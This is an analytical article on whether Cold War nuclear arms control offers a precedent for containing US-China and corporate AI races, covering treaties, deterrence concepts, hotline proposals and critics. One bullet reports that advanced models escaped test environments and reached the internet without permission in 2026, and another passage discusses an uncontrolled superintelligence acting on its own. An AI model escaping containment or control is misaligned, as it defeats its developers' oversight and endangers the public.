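# Nuclear arms race management as a precedent for containing AI races

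## The nuclear arms race, its agreements and the AI race: basic facts

The nuclear arms race was the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union to build more numerous and more capable nuclear weapons, from 1945 until the Cold War ended around 1990. During the race, the two governments also agreed to set up an emergency communications link, give up most kinds of nuclear test, limit their numbers of missile launchers and, eventually, let each other's inspectors into missile bases. They never fought a nuclear war. In the 2020s, companies and governments, chiefly in the United States and China, began competing to build more capable artificial intelligence. Some people who worry about where this competition leads see the nuclear case as a precedent, arguing that if two enemies could limit their arms race, AI rivals could limit theirs. Others think the comparison fails on the most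 important points.

### The race in outline

The United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and dropped two on Japan in August 1945. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, trace attempts to control the technology from November of that year, when the United States, Britain and Canada called for enforceable safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose such safeguards, and in June the United States presented it with the Baruch Plan for international control backed by inspections. The Soviet Union would not accept the plan. The commission kept arguing over where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb and the commission ended its work.

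Both countries then built hydrogen bombs, which were many times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. From the late 1950s they also built missiles that could carry these bombs between continents in about half an hour. Britain, France and China all had nuclear weapons by 1964. In October 1962 the superpowers came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They made their first agreements the following year, but the world's stock of warheads kept growing for another two decades.

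*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, estimates that the global nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. By the start of 2026 it had fallen to about 12,187, held by nine countries, with most of the decline in the 1990s. The United States and Russia still own some 86 percent of the total, and China, in third place, has around 620 warheads. These figures are estimates because governments keep the true numbers secret. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) gives the same 2026 total, but this is hardly an independent check, since Kristensen and Korda produce both estimates.

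The total number of nuclear warheads continues to shrink only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired long ago. The number available for military use, about 9,745, rose by roughly 130 during 2025, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

### The main agreements

The table lists the agreements by year of signature; several took effect later, and one has never taken effect. Mayhew and colleagues describe the earlier treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*, a Princeton lecture (Glaser, 2024), covers most of those and the later ones.

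| Signed | Agreement | Kind | What it did | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline agreement | Communication | Set up a direct emergency link between Washington and Moscow | Upgraded since, never terminated |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Testing | Banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | In force; France and China never joined |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Spread | Barred states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament | In force since 1970 |
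| 1972 | SALT I interim agreement | Numbers | Stopped the building of new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | Five-year term ended in 1977 |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Numbers | Limited each side to two missile-defence sites, later one, with up to 100 interceptors each | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Numbers | Eliminated US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | In force from 1988, collapsed in 2019 |
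| 1991 | START I | Numbers | Limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 6,000 warheads | In force from 1994, expired in 2009 |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Testing | Would ban all nuclear explosions everywhere | Not in force |
| 2010 | New START | Numbers | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers | In force from 2011, expired in February 2026 |

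Agreements on communication are meant to prevent unintended war and do not reduce arsenals. Limits on testing do not reduce existing arsenals either, but they make it harder to confirm that a new weapon design works. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on how many inspections each would allow on its soil, so they left underground tests legal. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban those too. It takes effect only when 44 listed states have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

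The agreements on numbers are the most varied group. SALT I counted launchers, while New START also counted the warheads on deployed missiles. The ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles, for a reason explained below under mutual vulnerability. The INF Treaty abolished a class of weapon, and the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. The NPT differs from the others because its main burden falls on states without nuclear weapons, which accept inspections of all their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957.

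Two signed treaties are missing from the table because they never took legal effect. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers at first, and to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The United States did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still said they would keep to its terms as long as the other did, and that arrangement lasted until the mid-1980s. The United States and Russia signed START II in 1993 and abandoned it in 2002. There is dispute over how much any of these agreements slowed the arms race and how much they only recorded what the two sides had already decided to do.

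### Four ideas behind the agreements

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit weapons or the risk of war. This broad sense of the term goes back to *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. The book's three aims for arms control were to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it came, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. Disarmament is one way to pursue these aims. A government can also practise arms control while adding weapons, if the additions make a surprise attack less tempting. Arms control can also work without a treaty in force, as when the United States and the Soviet Union observed SALT II for years although it was never ratified.

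Such cooperation is hard because of the security dilemma. When a state that feels threatened arms itself, its neighbour cannot tell whether the new weapons are for defence or attack, so it arms too. Both spend more and neither is safer, even if neither intends to attack. China's present build-up appears to fit this pattern. Beijing decided to enlarge its arsenal to counter what it perceives as a growing threat from other military powers, according to *The Aftermath*, an analysis of the end of New START by the Federation of American Scientists. In the United States, SIPRI reports, advocates of a larger arsenal now cite China's deployments as a reason to put more American warheads into service.

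Mutual vulnerability is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Neither can then gain by attacking, so both have a reason to avoid war. Mutual vulnerability also explains why the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. A country with a good shield might hope to strike first and stop the few surviving missiles its rival fired back, and the rival, fearing this, would build more missiles. By leaving themselves open to attack, the two sides removed one motive for building more. The Trump administration now plans a missile-defence system called Golden Dome. The Federation of American Scientists argues that its most ambitious version, a layered shield based in space, is incompatible with accepting mutual vulnerability.

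Finally, a confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. The standard example is advance notice of missile tests. A radar operator who knows that a launch is coming will not mistake it for an attack. The United States and Russia have an agreement to give such notice, and so do Russia and China. *From declaration to feasibility*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think-tank, points out that China has refused to sign further agreements of this kind, yet told Washington and others beforehand about the missiles it test-fired into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The United States and Russia also run risk reduction centres, staffed around the clock, to pass such messages. On 11 September 2001 the American government used its centre to assure Moscow that the heightened alert of US forces was not aimed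 at Russia.

### Where the nuclear agreements stand in 2026

New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had extended it for five years in 2021, but in 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and the two countries stopped exchanging data. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for one more year, without inspections. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea. According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026), his government never formally answered.

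The United States says it wants a broader treaty. New START did not cover China or Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Kristensen and colleagues count nearly 1,800. China replied in February that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage, and that the two countries with much larger arsenals should cut theirs first. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would stay within the expired treaty's limits for as long as the United States did. Either country can stop observing the limits at any time, and neither can now inspect the other.

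The NPT is still in force, but its members no longer agree on much. They hold a review conference every five years, and SIPRI notes that the one that closed on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document. The chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles but still could not get consensus, according to Perry World House (2026), a global-affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

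On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint statement. It has four short points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons, according to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In that point the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", words from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 joint statement at Geneva, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. They also said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they set no date for it and did not mention limits on arsenals. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented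 summit* (2026).

No treaty now limits how many nuclear weapons the United States and Russia have. The older test ban and the NPT remain in force, and the two countries still carry out many of the risk-reduction measures they negotiated during the Cold War. China has few such arrangements with Russia and, as ECFR observes, barely any with the United States.

### What an AI race is, and what containing it could mean

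An AI race is a competition between states or companies to build more capable AI first, in which each fears falling behind if it slows down alone. This fear distinguishes a race from ordinary competition between firms, which people rarely want to contain. The worry is that the security dilemma will recur. A developer may believe that everyone should take more time to test a system, but release it anyway because a rival would otherwise get there first.

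The AI race has two layers. In one, companies compete to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems at a given time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. In the other, governments compete, above all those of the United States and China. They fund research, buy AI for their armed forces and try to secure compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI systems need. Two American companies that are rivals in the first layer are, from Beijing's point of view, on the same side in the second.

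AI companies want customers, investment and scarce researchers, while governments want economic growth and military advantage. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, so the prizes are harder to list than they were for the bomb. Perry World House argues that armed forces gain more from a technology through training, doctrine and routine than from having invented it. On that view, a research lead may be worth little for years. Many people in the industry instead believe that AI able to do AI research would speed up its own improvement and let whoever had it first pull away from everyone else. They think the AI race may have a finishing line, unlike the nuclear race, in which either side could always add another missile.

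"Containing" such a race can mean at least three things. The most demanding is slowing development. The leading developers would agree, or their governments would make them agree, to delay the training of more capable systems or space it out. The closest nuclear precedent is the test bans, because they also limited what could be developed next.

A narrower aim is to limit only the most dangerous systems or uses. Governments might forbid systems that could help to make biological weapons, restrict who may hold them, or keep AI out of certain decisions, most obviously the launch of nuclear weapons. Perry World House writes that governments have readily disowned the idea of a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear command systems today mainly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance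 needs and running training simulators.

The third and most modest meaning is fewer accidents and misunderstandings. Rivals would warn each other of serious incidents, agree on what words like "safety" refer to, and keep a line open for emergencies, all while building as fast as before. The hotline served this purpose for nuclear weapons, and the contacts on AI between Washington and Beijing in 2026 have so far been mostly of this type. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, which could mean any of the three. The wider debate is similarly vague. The success of the 1963 hotline is decent evidence that rivals can agree to talk in an emergency, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to slow down.

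## The case that nuclear history shows AI races can be contained

People who draw hope from the nuclear race seldom set out every step of their reasoning. Stated in full, and as strongly as the history allows, the argument has six premises:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies racing to build a technology that could destroy them both. (Historical)
2. They still agreed on emergency channels, test bans, ceilings on missiles and, in the end, inspections. (Historical)
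3. They never fought a nuclear war. (Historical)
4. The agreements deserve part of the credit, because they made the race smaller and war less likely than either would otherwise have been. (Causal)
5. The countries and companies racing to build advanced AI have a comparable shared interest in avoiding disaster. (About AI)
6. The tools that limited the nuclear race, or adapted versions of them, would work on AI. (About AI)

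Governments can therefore contain an AI race with tools they already know how to use.

The argument is persuasive in large part because the superpowers reached nuclear agreements despite bad starting conditions. They traded little, backed opposite sides in wars in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and had failed completely in their first attempt at nuclear control, the Baruch Plan. The United States and China trade on a huge scale, and both want the civilian benefits of AI, which a serious crisis would put at risk. An optimist can argue that agreement should come more easily this time.

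Hardly anyone disputes the historical premises. The causal premise, that arms treaties helped prevent war, often goes unstated, although two rivals could sign treaties and avoid war for other reasons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) do state it in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, writing that limits on missile defences, warheads and whole classes of missile have "demonstrably" made armed conflict less likely and less severe. "Demonstrably" is a bold word, and because nobody can observe a Cold War without the treaties, the case has to rest on what particular agreements changed.

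Fujimoto and Benz think that arms control in its current state is unprepared for frontier models in warfare, and that it may be too early for AI arms control. So someone can believe that the nuclear agreements worked and still doubt that similar ones would work for AI. Mauricio Baker examined that doubt, as it applies to inspections and monitoring, in a 2023 study of nuclear verification.

### Three conclusions of different strength

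Someone who says that nuclear history gives grounds for hope about AI may mean any of three things.

| Conclusion | What it claims | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | AI rivals can reach agreement | 1, 2 and a minimal version of 5 |
| Middle | They probably will, once the danger is plain | 1, 2, 5 and 6, plus an account of why the nuclear agreements came about |
| Strong | Race risk is an ordinary governance problem and no special ground for pessimism | All six, plus a claim that the risk left over was acceptable |

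The weak conclusion, that enemies can sometimes agree, needs only one example, whether or not the treaties prevented a war. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) takes roughly this position, saying that any such effort would be challenging but that "it might be feasible in some cases". This claim is hard to dispute, but it would hold even if the rivals agreed only on a hotline.

The middle conclusion requires an explanation of why the nuclear agreements happened when they did. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) gives one that would support it. Henry Kissinger had helped to negotiate SALT I as Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and Graham Allison is a Harvard political scientist. They write that by 1962, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful US first strike. On their account,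 both governments tried to escape this vulnerability, then learned to limit themselves and each other because they eventually saw that they could not escape it.

The failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 is awkward for this case, because Hiroshima had already made the danger about as plain as it could be. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports one explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If they are right, agreement becomes likely when the danger is plain and neither side still expects to win. The second condition may be hard to meet in AI if each side hopes to be first across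 a finishing line.

Both of these conclusions concern whether rivals will agree, and an agreement may contain very little. Any claim that signing would make the world safer relies on the causal premise. The strong conclusion depends on that premise entirely, and it also requires the remaining danger to have been tolerable, so that the absence of nuclear war reflects good management and not mainly luck.

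### What the rivals would have in common

Kissinger and Allison describe three "islands of shared interests" that the superpowers discovered. Neither government wanted more countries to have the bomb. They also didn't want terrorists or rogue groups in either country to obtain a weapon, so they discussed how they kept their arsenals secure. And once each could destroy the other, both wanted to avoid war with each other.

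Efforts to contain nuclear weapons have counterparts in AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) proposes that the United States and China use their joint lead to keep the most capable models out of other hands. Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has in mind capabilities like those of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. He bases the proposal on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which he admits is itself in danger of unravelling.

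A second shared interest is keeping control of AI systems. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. All states therefore have a reason to share ways to make such systems do what their developers intend. Similarly, the United States shared information during the Cold War about permissive action links, the electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code.

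Sharing safety technology with a rival is hard. Hatz summarises a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of when the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing more complex technology required more trust and technical cooperation, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A method for controlling an advanced AI system could well reveal a good deal about how its owner built the system.

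The third interest is avoiding an accidental war. The Brookings Institution, a think-tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the dialogue has lasted through periods of high tension because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust", since both governments see that AI could cause unintended escalation. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Brookings' Tsinghua partner CISS, calls on the two major AI powers to work together on governing the technology. Neither institute is a neutral judge of its own dialogue, and neither can commit its government, but seven years of meetings are some evidence that the interest is real.

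Ferguson thinks China should want to move beyond dialogue soon. He says arms limitation had to wait until the 1970s because the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States in strategic forces. Because China is behind in AI, he argues, it is vulnerable to a pre-emptive American move and so has a reason to negotiate now.

The nuclear precedent counts against Ferguson's argument for a deal more than it supports it. He compares the present to the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union, then the weaker side, rejected American terms and built its own bomb. He also fears that the same sense of vulnerability could lead China to seize the Taiwan Strait, and with it the factories that make nearly all of the most advanced chips. His argument may still be right, but it rests on a judgement about Beijing's interests today.

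### Which tools to borrow

ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) finds its main encouragement in SALT. Each side could check compliance with its own satellites and sensors, so the talks did not depend on sending inspectors into the other's territory. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants international limits on dangerous AI, says this showed that "even bitter rivals could find ways to cooperate". The group concedes that SALT did not reduce arsenals, but credits it with slowing the race and preparing the way for later cuts. For AI, it suggests starting with shared technical standards and outside audits, then building an international organisation to stop dangerous systems from spreading. The organisation would also fund beneficial uses, so that every member had a stake in it.

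Kissinger and Allison propose talks between the American and Chinese presidents, an advisory group of scientists from both countries and, in time, an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. They dismiss three more ambitious proposals from 2023 (Elon Musk's six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI and Gary Marcus's global governing body) as repeats of nuclear proposals that failed. They argue that each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and that no great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Two of the best-known advocates of the nuclear precedent therefore believe it supports limits on the most dangerous AI systems and uses but counts against a general halt.

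*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024), a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, recommends starting small, with a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT). One government takes a voluntary step to lower the risk, then keeps trying to persuade its rivals to match it. McNamara thinks the European Union is the most likely to go first, partly because it is behind in AI and would benefit from a slower race. This weakens the proposal, because the countries in the lead have little reason to match a concession when the EU gave up almost nothing to make it.

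McNamara sees some promise in a treaty that would stigmatise dangerous kinds of AI, as the NPT stigmatised acquiring nuclear weapons. But the NPT took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into effect, and AI is much easier to copy than a bomb. In January 2024 he considered even a narrow agreement on military uses unlikely. He was somewhat too pessimistic, because that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This supports the weak conclusion only slightly, because neither country had to give up anything it was known to want.

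The most specific borrowing came in September 2026 from two participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Their concern is that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, or launch a cyber operation, and leave the other government minutes to decide whether it was under attack. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report, describes what they want:

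- Only humans could start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure (Sisson).
- AI could not decide independently to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and energy, finance and healthcare would also have protection (Jiang).
- The two countries would share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that neither could use the phrase to cover much greater machine autonomy than the other had in mind (Jiang).
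- A dedicated military hotline would let one side explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation (Jiang).

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. In nuclear policy, "safeguards" normally means inspections, but the measures Reuters describes include none and would not slow AI development. They belong with the hotline and the confidence-building measures, and to some extent with limits on particular uses.

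Even the hotline may not help, because Chinese officials might not answer it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that they refused to answer American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says officials in Beijing will not talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Jiang wants a hotline because automated exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene, but a line that nobody has authority to answer would not solve that problem. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Washington announced plans for its own AI incident line later the same month, although the Trump-Xi summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

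The Center for American Progress, a liberal think-tank in Washington, also wants an "AI red phone", but it would have the two governments define in advance what kind of threat from frontier AI should make them slow its development. This policy is close to the middle conclusion. It would work only if both governments recognised the threat when it came and then acted as they had promised.

### An argument for a treaty, not for calm

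The people who cite the precedent most favorably are often very worried about AI. Kissinger and Allison thought the prospect of catastrophe was serious enough that governments had to act at once, and they found it "difficult to be optimistic" that today's leaders would do as well as their predecessors. Ferguson warns that humanity is in grave danger of destruction unless the races between companies and between superpowers slow down. He wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

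ControlAI declines to call the nuclear outcome a success. It lists close calls in 1962, 1983 and 1995 as evidence that the world has accepted far too much risk, and it regrets the failure of the Baruch Plan. It cites the Cold War as evidence that enemies can cooperate, but rejects the level of danger they settled for. All these authors think the history shows that governments can reach a treaty if they make the effort, and none expects one without it.

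None of them defends the strong conclusion that race risk is an ordinary governance problem. A defender could begin with a list in Ferguson's paper of industries that learned to manage their hazards. Private laboratories certified electrical goods in the 1890s, stockbrokers accepted supervision after the crash of 1929, and every American nuclear utility joined a common safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Ferguson quotes Andy Hall, who says such arrangements need expert independent assessment, consequences for staying out, broad participation, and a backstop from regulators, insurers or courts. Ferguson thinks nothing comparable exists yet for AI, although governments could in theory build it.

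That might be enough for a race between companies in one country, but no regulator or court has comparable power to enforce an agreement between the United States and China. The nuclear precedent offers no such enforcer either, because the superpowers enforced their agreements mainly by threatening to stop complying.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander come closest to treating the matter as routine, in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They object to handling the US-China dialogue as an arms control negotiation, so their case does not rest on the nuclear precedent. They prefer regular technical exchanges on problems such as cyberattacks and biological misuse, which they consider more realistic than formal agreements or reciprocal concessions, according to a summary by PYMNTS, a business news site.

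## The case that the nuclear precedent fails, and the view that only parts of it carry over

Critics raise two independent objections to the argument from nuclear history. Some deny that the agreements deserve the credit they get for an outcome that they think was due in good part to luck, and they don't consider a race that left more than 12,000 warheads behind a model to copy. Others accept the nuclear record, and some of them think well of Cold War diplomacy, but they deny that AI is similar enough to nuclear weapons for the record to matter.

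### Doubts about the nuclear record

A 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, republished in Russian by Minval Politika as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* ("The problem of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI"), challenges the nuclear record as a precedent for AI, starting with the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 John F. Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would have nuclear weapons within a decade. Nine have them today, and the NPT usually gets the credit.

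The essay gives other reasons why particular countries stopped. South Korea and Taiwan dropped early programmes under intense American pressure, which combined promises of protection with threats to end military support. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes in Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland thought the bomb too expensive, and Argentina and Brazil lost interest after becoming democracies. South Africa built six warheads, then dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build the bomb and succeeded.

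The treaty is still useful, because a government pressuring Taiwan or Libya can do more if it has an agreed rule to point to. But the United States could threaten to abandon an ally, and Israel could bomb a weaker enemy, and neither method would work between the United States and China. For AI, this part of the nuclear record is therefore mainly relevant to how the two leading countries might restrain everyone else.

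The essay is equally doubtful of the common view that arms talks, hotlines and careful deterrence explain the 81 years without nuclear war, since in October 1962 Washington and Moscow were one or two decisions away from a nuclear exchange. Even some people who like the comparison concede that luck played a part. An OpenAI paper on international security suggests that the early Cold War may be the closest analogue to AI's effect on world politics, but says that period involved "harrowing close calls and a great degree of luck".

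The nuclear record is also incomplete. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, expects a more dangerous era unless governments agree on new restraints, because the United States, Russia and China all want to upgrade their arsenals. If a nuclear war broke out in 2030, few people would still recommend the Cold War treaties as a model, although the treaties would not have changed.

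### How people who expect coordination to fail read the same history

Someone who expects an AI catastrophe because rivals will fail to coordinate can accept almost every fact in the optimists' account. The Baruch Plan failed even though only one country had the bomb and the two future rivals had just won a war as allies. The world's stockpile kept growing for 23 years after their first agreements. Real limits came only after the race had reached the point its opponents most feared, when each side could destroy the other.

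The world could survive reaching that point because a nuclear arsenal does nothing until someone fires it, deliberately or by mistake. A superintelligence that its makers could not control might act without anyone deciding to use it. The pessimistic reading depends heavily on this claim about AI, which nuclear history can neither support nor refute.

Hatz summarises two studies that give further grounds for pessimism. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord looked at secrecy in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, and found that Soviet spies had penetrated even its security. He infers that the key ideas of an advanced AI project would leak too, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have very little time to work on safety before they caught up.

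Stafford and colleagues built a mathematical model that combines the security dilemma with features of a patent race, such as uncertainty and a prize for coming first. In the model, better safety work can increase total risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. The model shows that these outcomes are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

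In a Bloomberg Opinion column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth uses game theory to explain why AI may be harder to stabilise than the Cold War was. He begins with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by racing while the other holds back, next best if both hold back, worse if both race, and worst by holding back alone. Racing is the better choice whatever the other player does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had both held back.

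Repetition can change the result. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 5, 3, 1 and 0 points a round, and each player will respond to a single betrayal by racing from then on. A player who cheats gains 2 points once but loses 2 points in every later round. Restraint therefore scores at least as well as cheating if the chance of another round is at least one half. Kluth thinks repeated play of this kind produced the stability of Cold War deterrence. If the AI race has a finishing line, however, a player near it may expect few further rounds and have little reason to hold back.

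Kluth thinks a better comparison for AI may be chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The worst outcome is that neither swerves. Each driver tries to win by making the other fear a crash, which means deliberately raising the risk of one. The comparison is too hopeful about AI in one respect, because either driver can prevent the crash by swerving, but one developer that lost control of a superintelligence might cause a disaster alone, however careful its rivals were.

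### Accepting the record and denying the likeness

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, have no quarrel with the nuclear record. They write that the superpowers avoided catastrophe through dialogue and that the United States and China can do the same. They nonetheless think the differences between the technologies outweigh the similarities. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for AI Frontiers, are harsher and call AI policy based on the analogy conceptually flawed. Between them, these critics and the *Foreign Affairs* essay list five main differences:

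- AI has general uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and a reactor can run without the two processes that produce material for bombs. AI has no such dividing line, and a system that helps chemists to design drugs might also help a terrorist to make a nerve toxin.
- Private companies build it. In 2023 firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two, by Klyman and Piliero's count.
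- Software copies easily. Intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing a shipment of centrifuges, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly. Users can also strip out its safeguards cheaply by training it a little further.
- It moves fast. Companies develop AI more quickly than governments can regulate it, while the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to set up.
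- AI has had no Hiroshima. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that advanced models had got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission. This alarmed Washington, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale harm. The *Foreign Affairs* essay therefore doubts that they can sustain pressure for lasting oversight.

Horowitz and Kahn argue mainly that governments would find it harder to withhold the inputs to AI than nuclear material. They describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, whose members supply nuclear material for power stations and refuse it to countries that want bombs. A cartel needs to control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. In AI, advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines it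 relies on. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's best chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

Smuggling is weaker evidence against the nuclear precedent than it looks, because nuclear controls were also imperfect. Five countries besides the NPT's recognised nuclear powers built the bomb, including South Africa, yet the number of nuclear states stayed in single figures. The critics also disagree with each other about whether controlling inputs can work. Klyman and Piliero think nuclear technology and AI both depend on scarce physical inputs, and that governments could use chips to control who builds the most advanced models, but they are pessimistic about what happens once a model exists.

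Horowitz and Kahn also think the value of AI rises gradually, whereas even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position. They allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. People who want a treaty often worry about that possibility, so the two sides are partly arguing about different technologies. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, falling slightly behind does a country little harm, which should make a race easier to slow.

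They are also mostly concerned with keeping AI from spreading to more countries and users, as the NPT did with the bomb, rather than with the nuclear precedent as a whole. SALT-style limits between the United States and China would not require a cartel, although the two governments would still have to decide what to count.

All of these critics still want AI to be governed. Horowitz and Kahn prefer technical standards and bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero would limit behaviour where governments cannot limit the technology. They cite the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrained dangerous manoeuvres by warships. The Incidents at Sea Agreement dates from the Cold War, so they have not abandoned that precedent altogether.

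### What makes a weapon controllable

Nuclear weapons are one of many kinds of weapons that people have tried to restrict. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compare these attempts, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They find that success depends on whether states want control and can make it work.

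Whether states want to limit a weapon depends on its military value, weighed against what Scharre and Lamberth call its horribleness, meaning the needless suffering, harm to civilians, or threat to political stability it causes. Military value matters most. States have mostly stopped using chemical weapons but have kept nuclear weapons, which are more horrible but also much more useful.

Whether states can make arms control work depends on four conditions. They need a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, the practical ability to stay behind it, and some way of checking on each other. Control also works better when fewer states have to agree. The ban on permanently blinding lasers worked partly because it was simple and left armies free to dazzle an enemy temporarily. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines and bombing allowed some uses and forbade others, and they collapsed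 in wartime. Whether agreements held depended heavily on fear that the enemy would reply in kind and little on whether the agreements were legally binding.

The American-Soviet treaties had complicated terms, which seems to break the rule about simplicity. Scharre and Lamberth explain that these terms were workable because only two parties had to accept them and they applied in peacetime.

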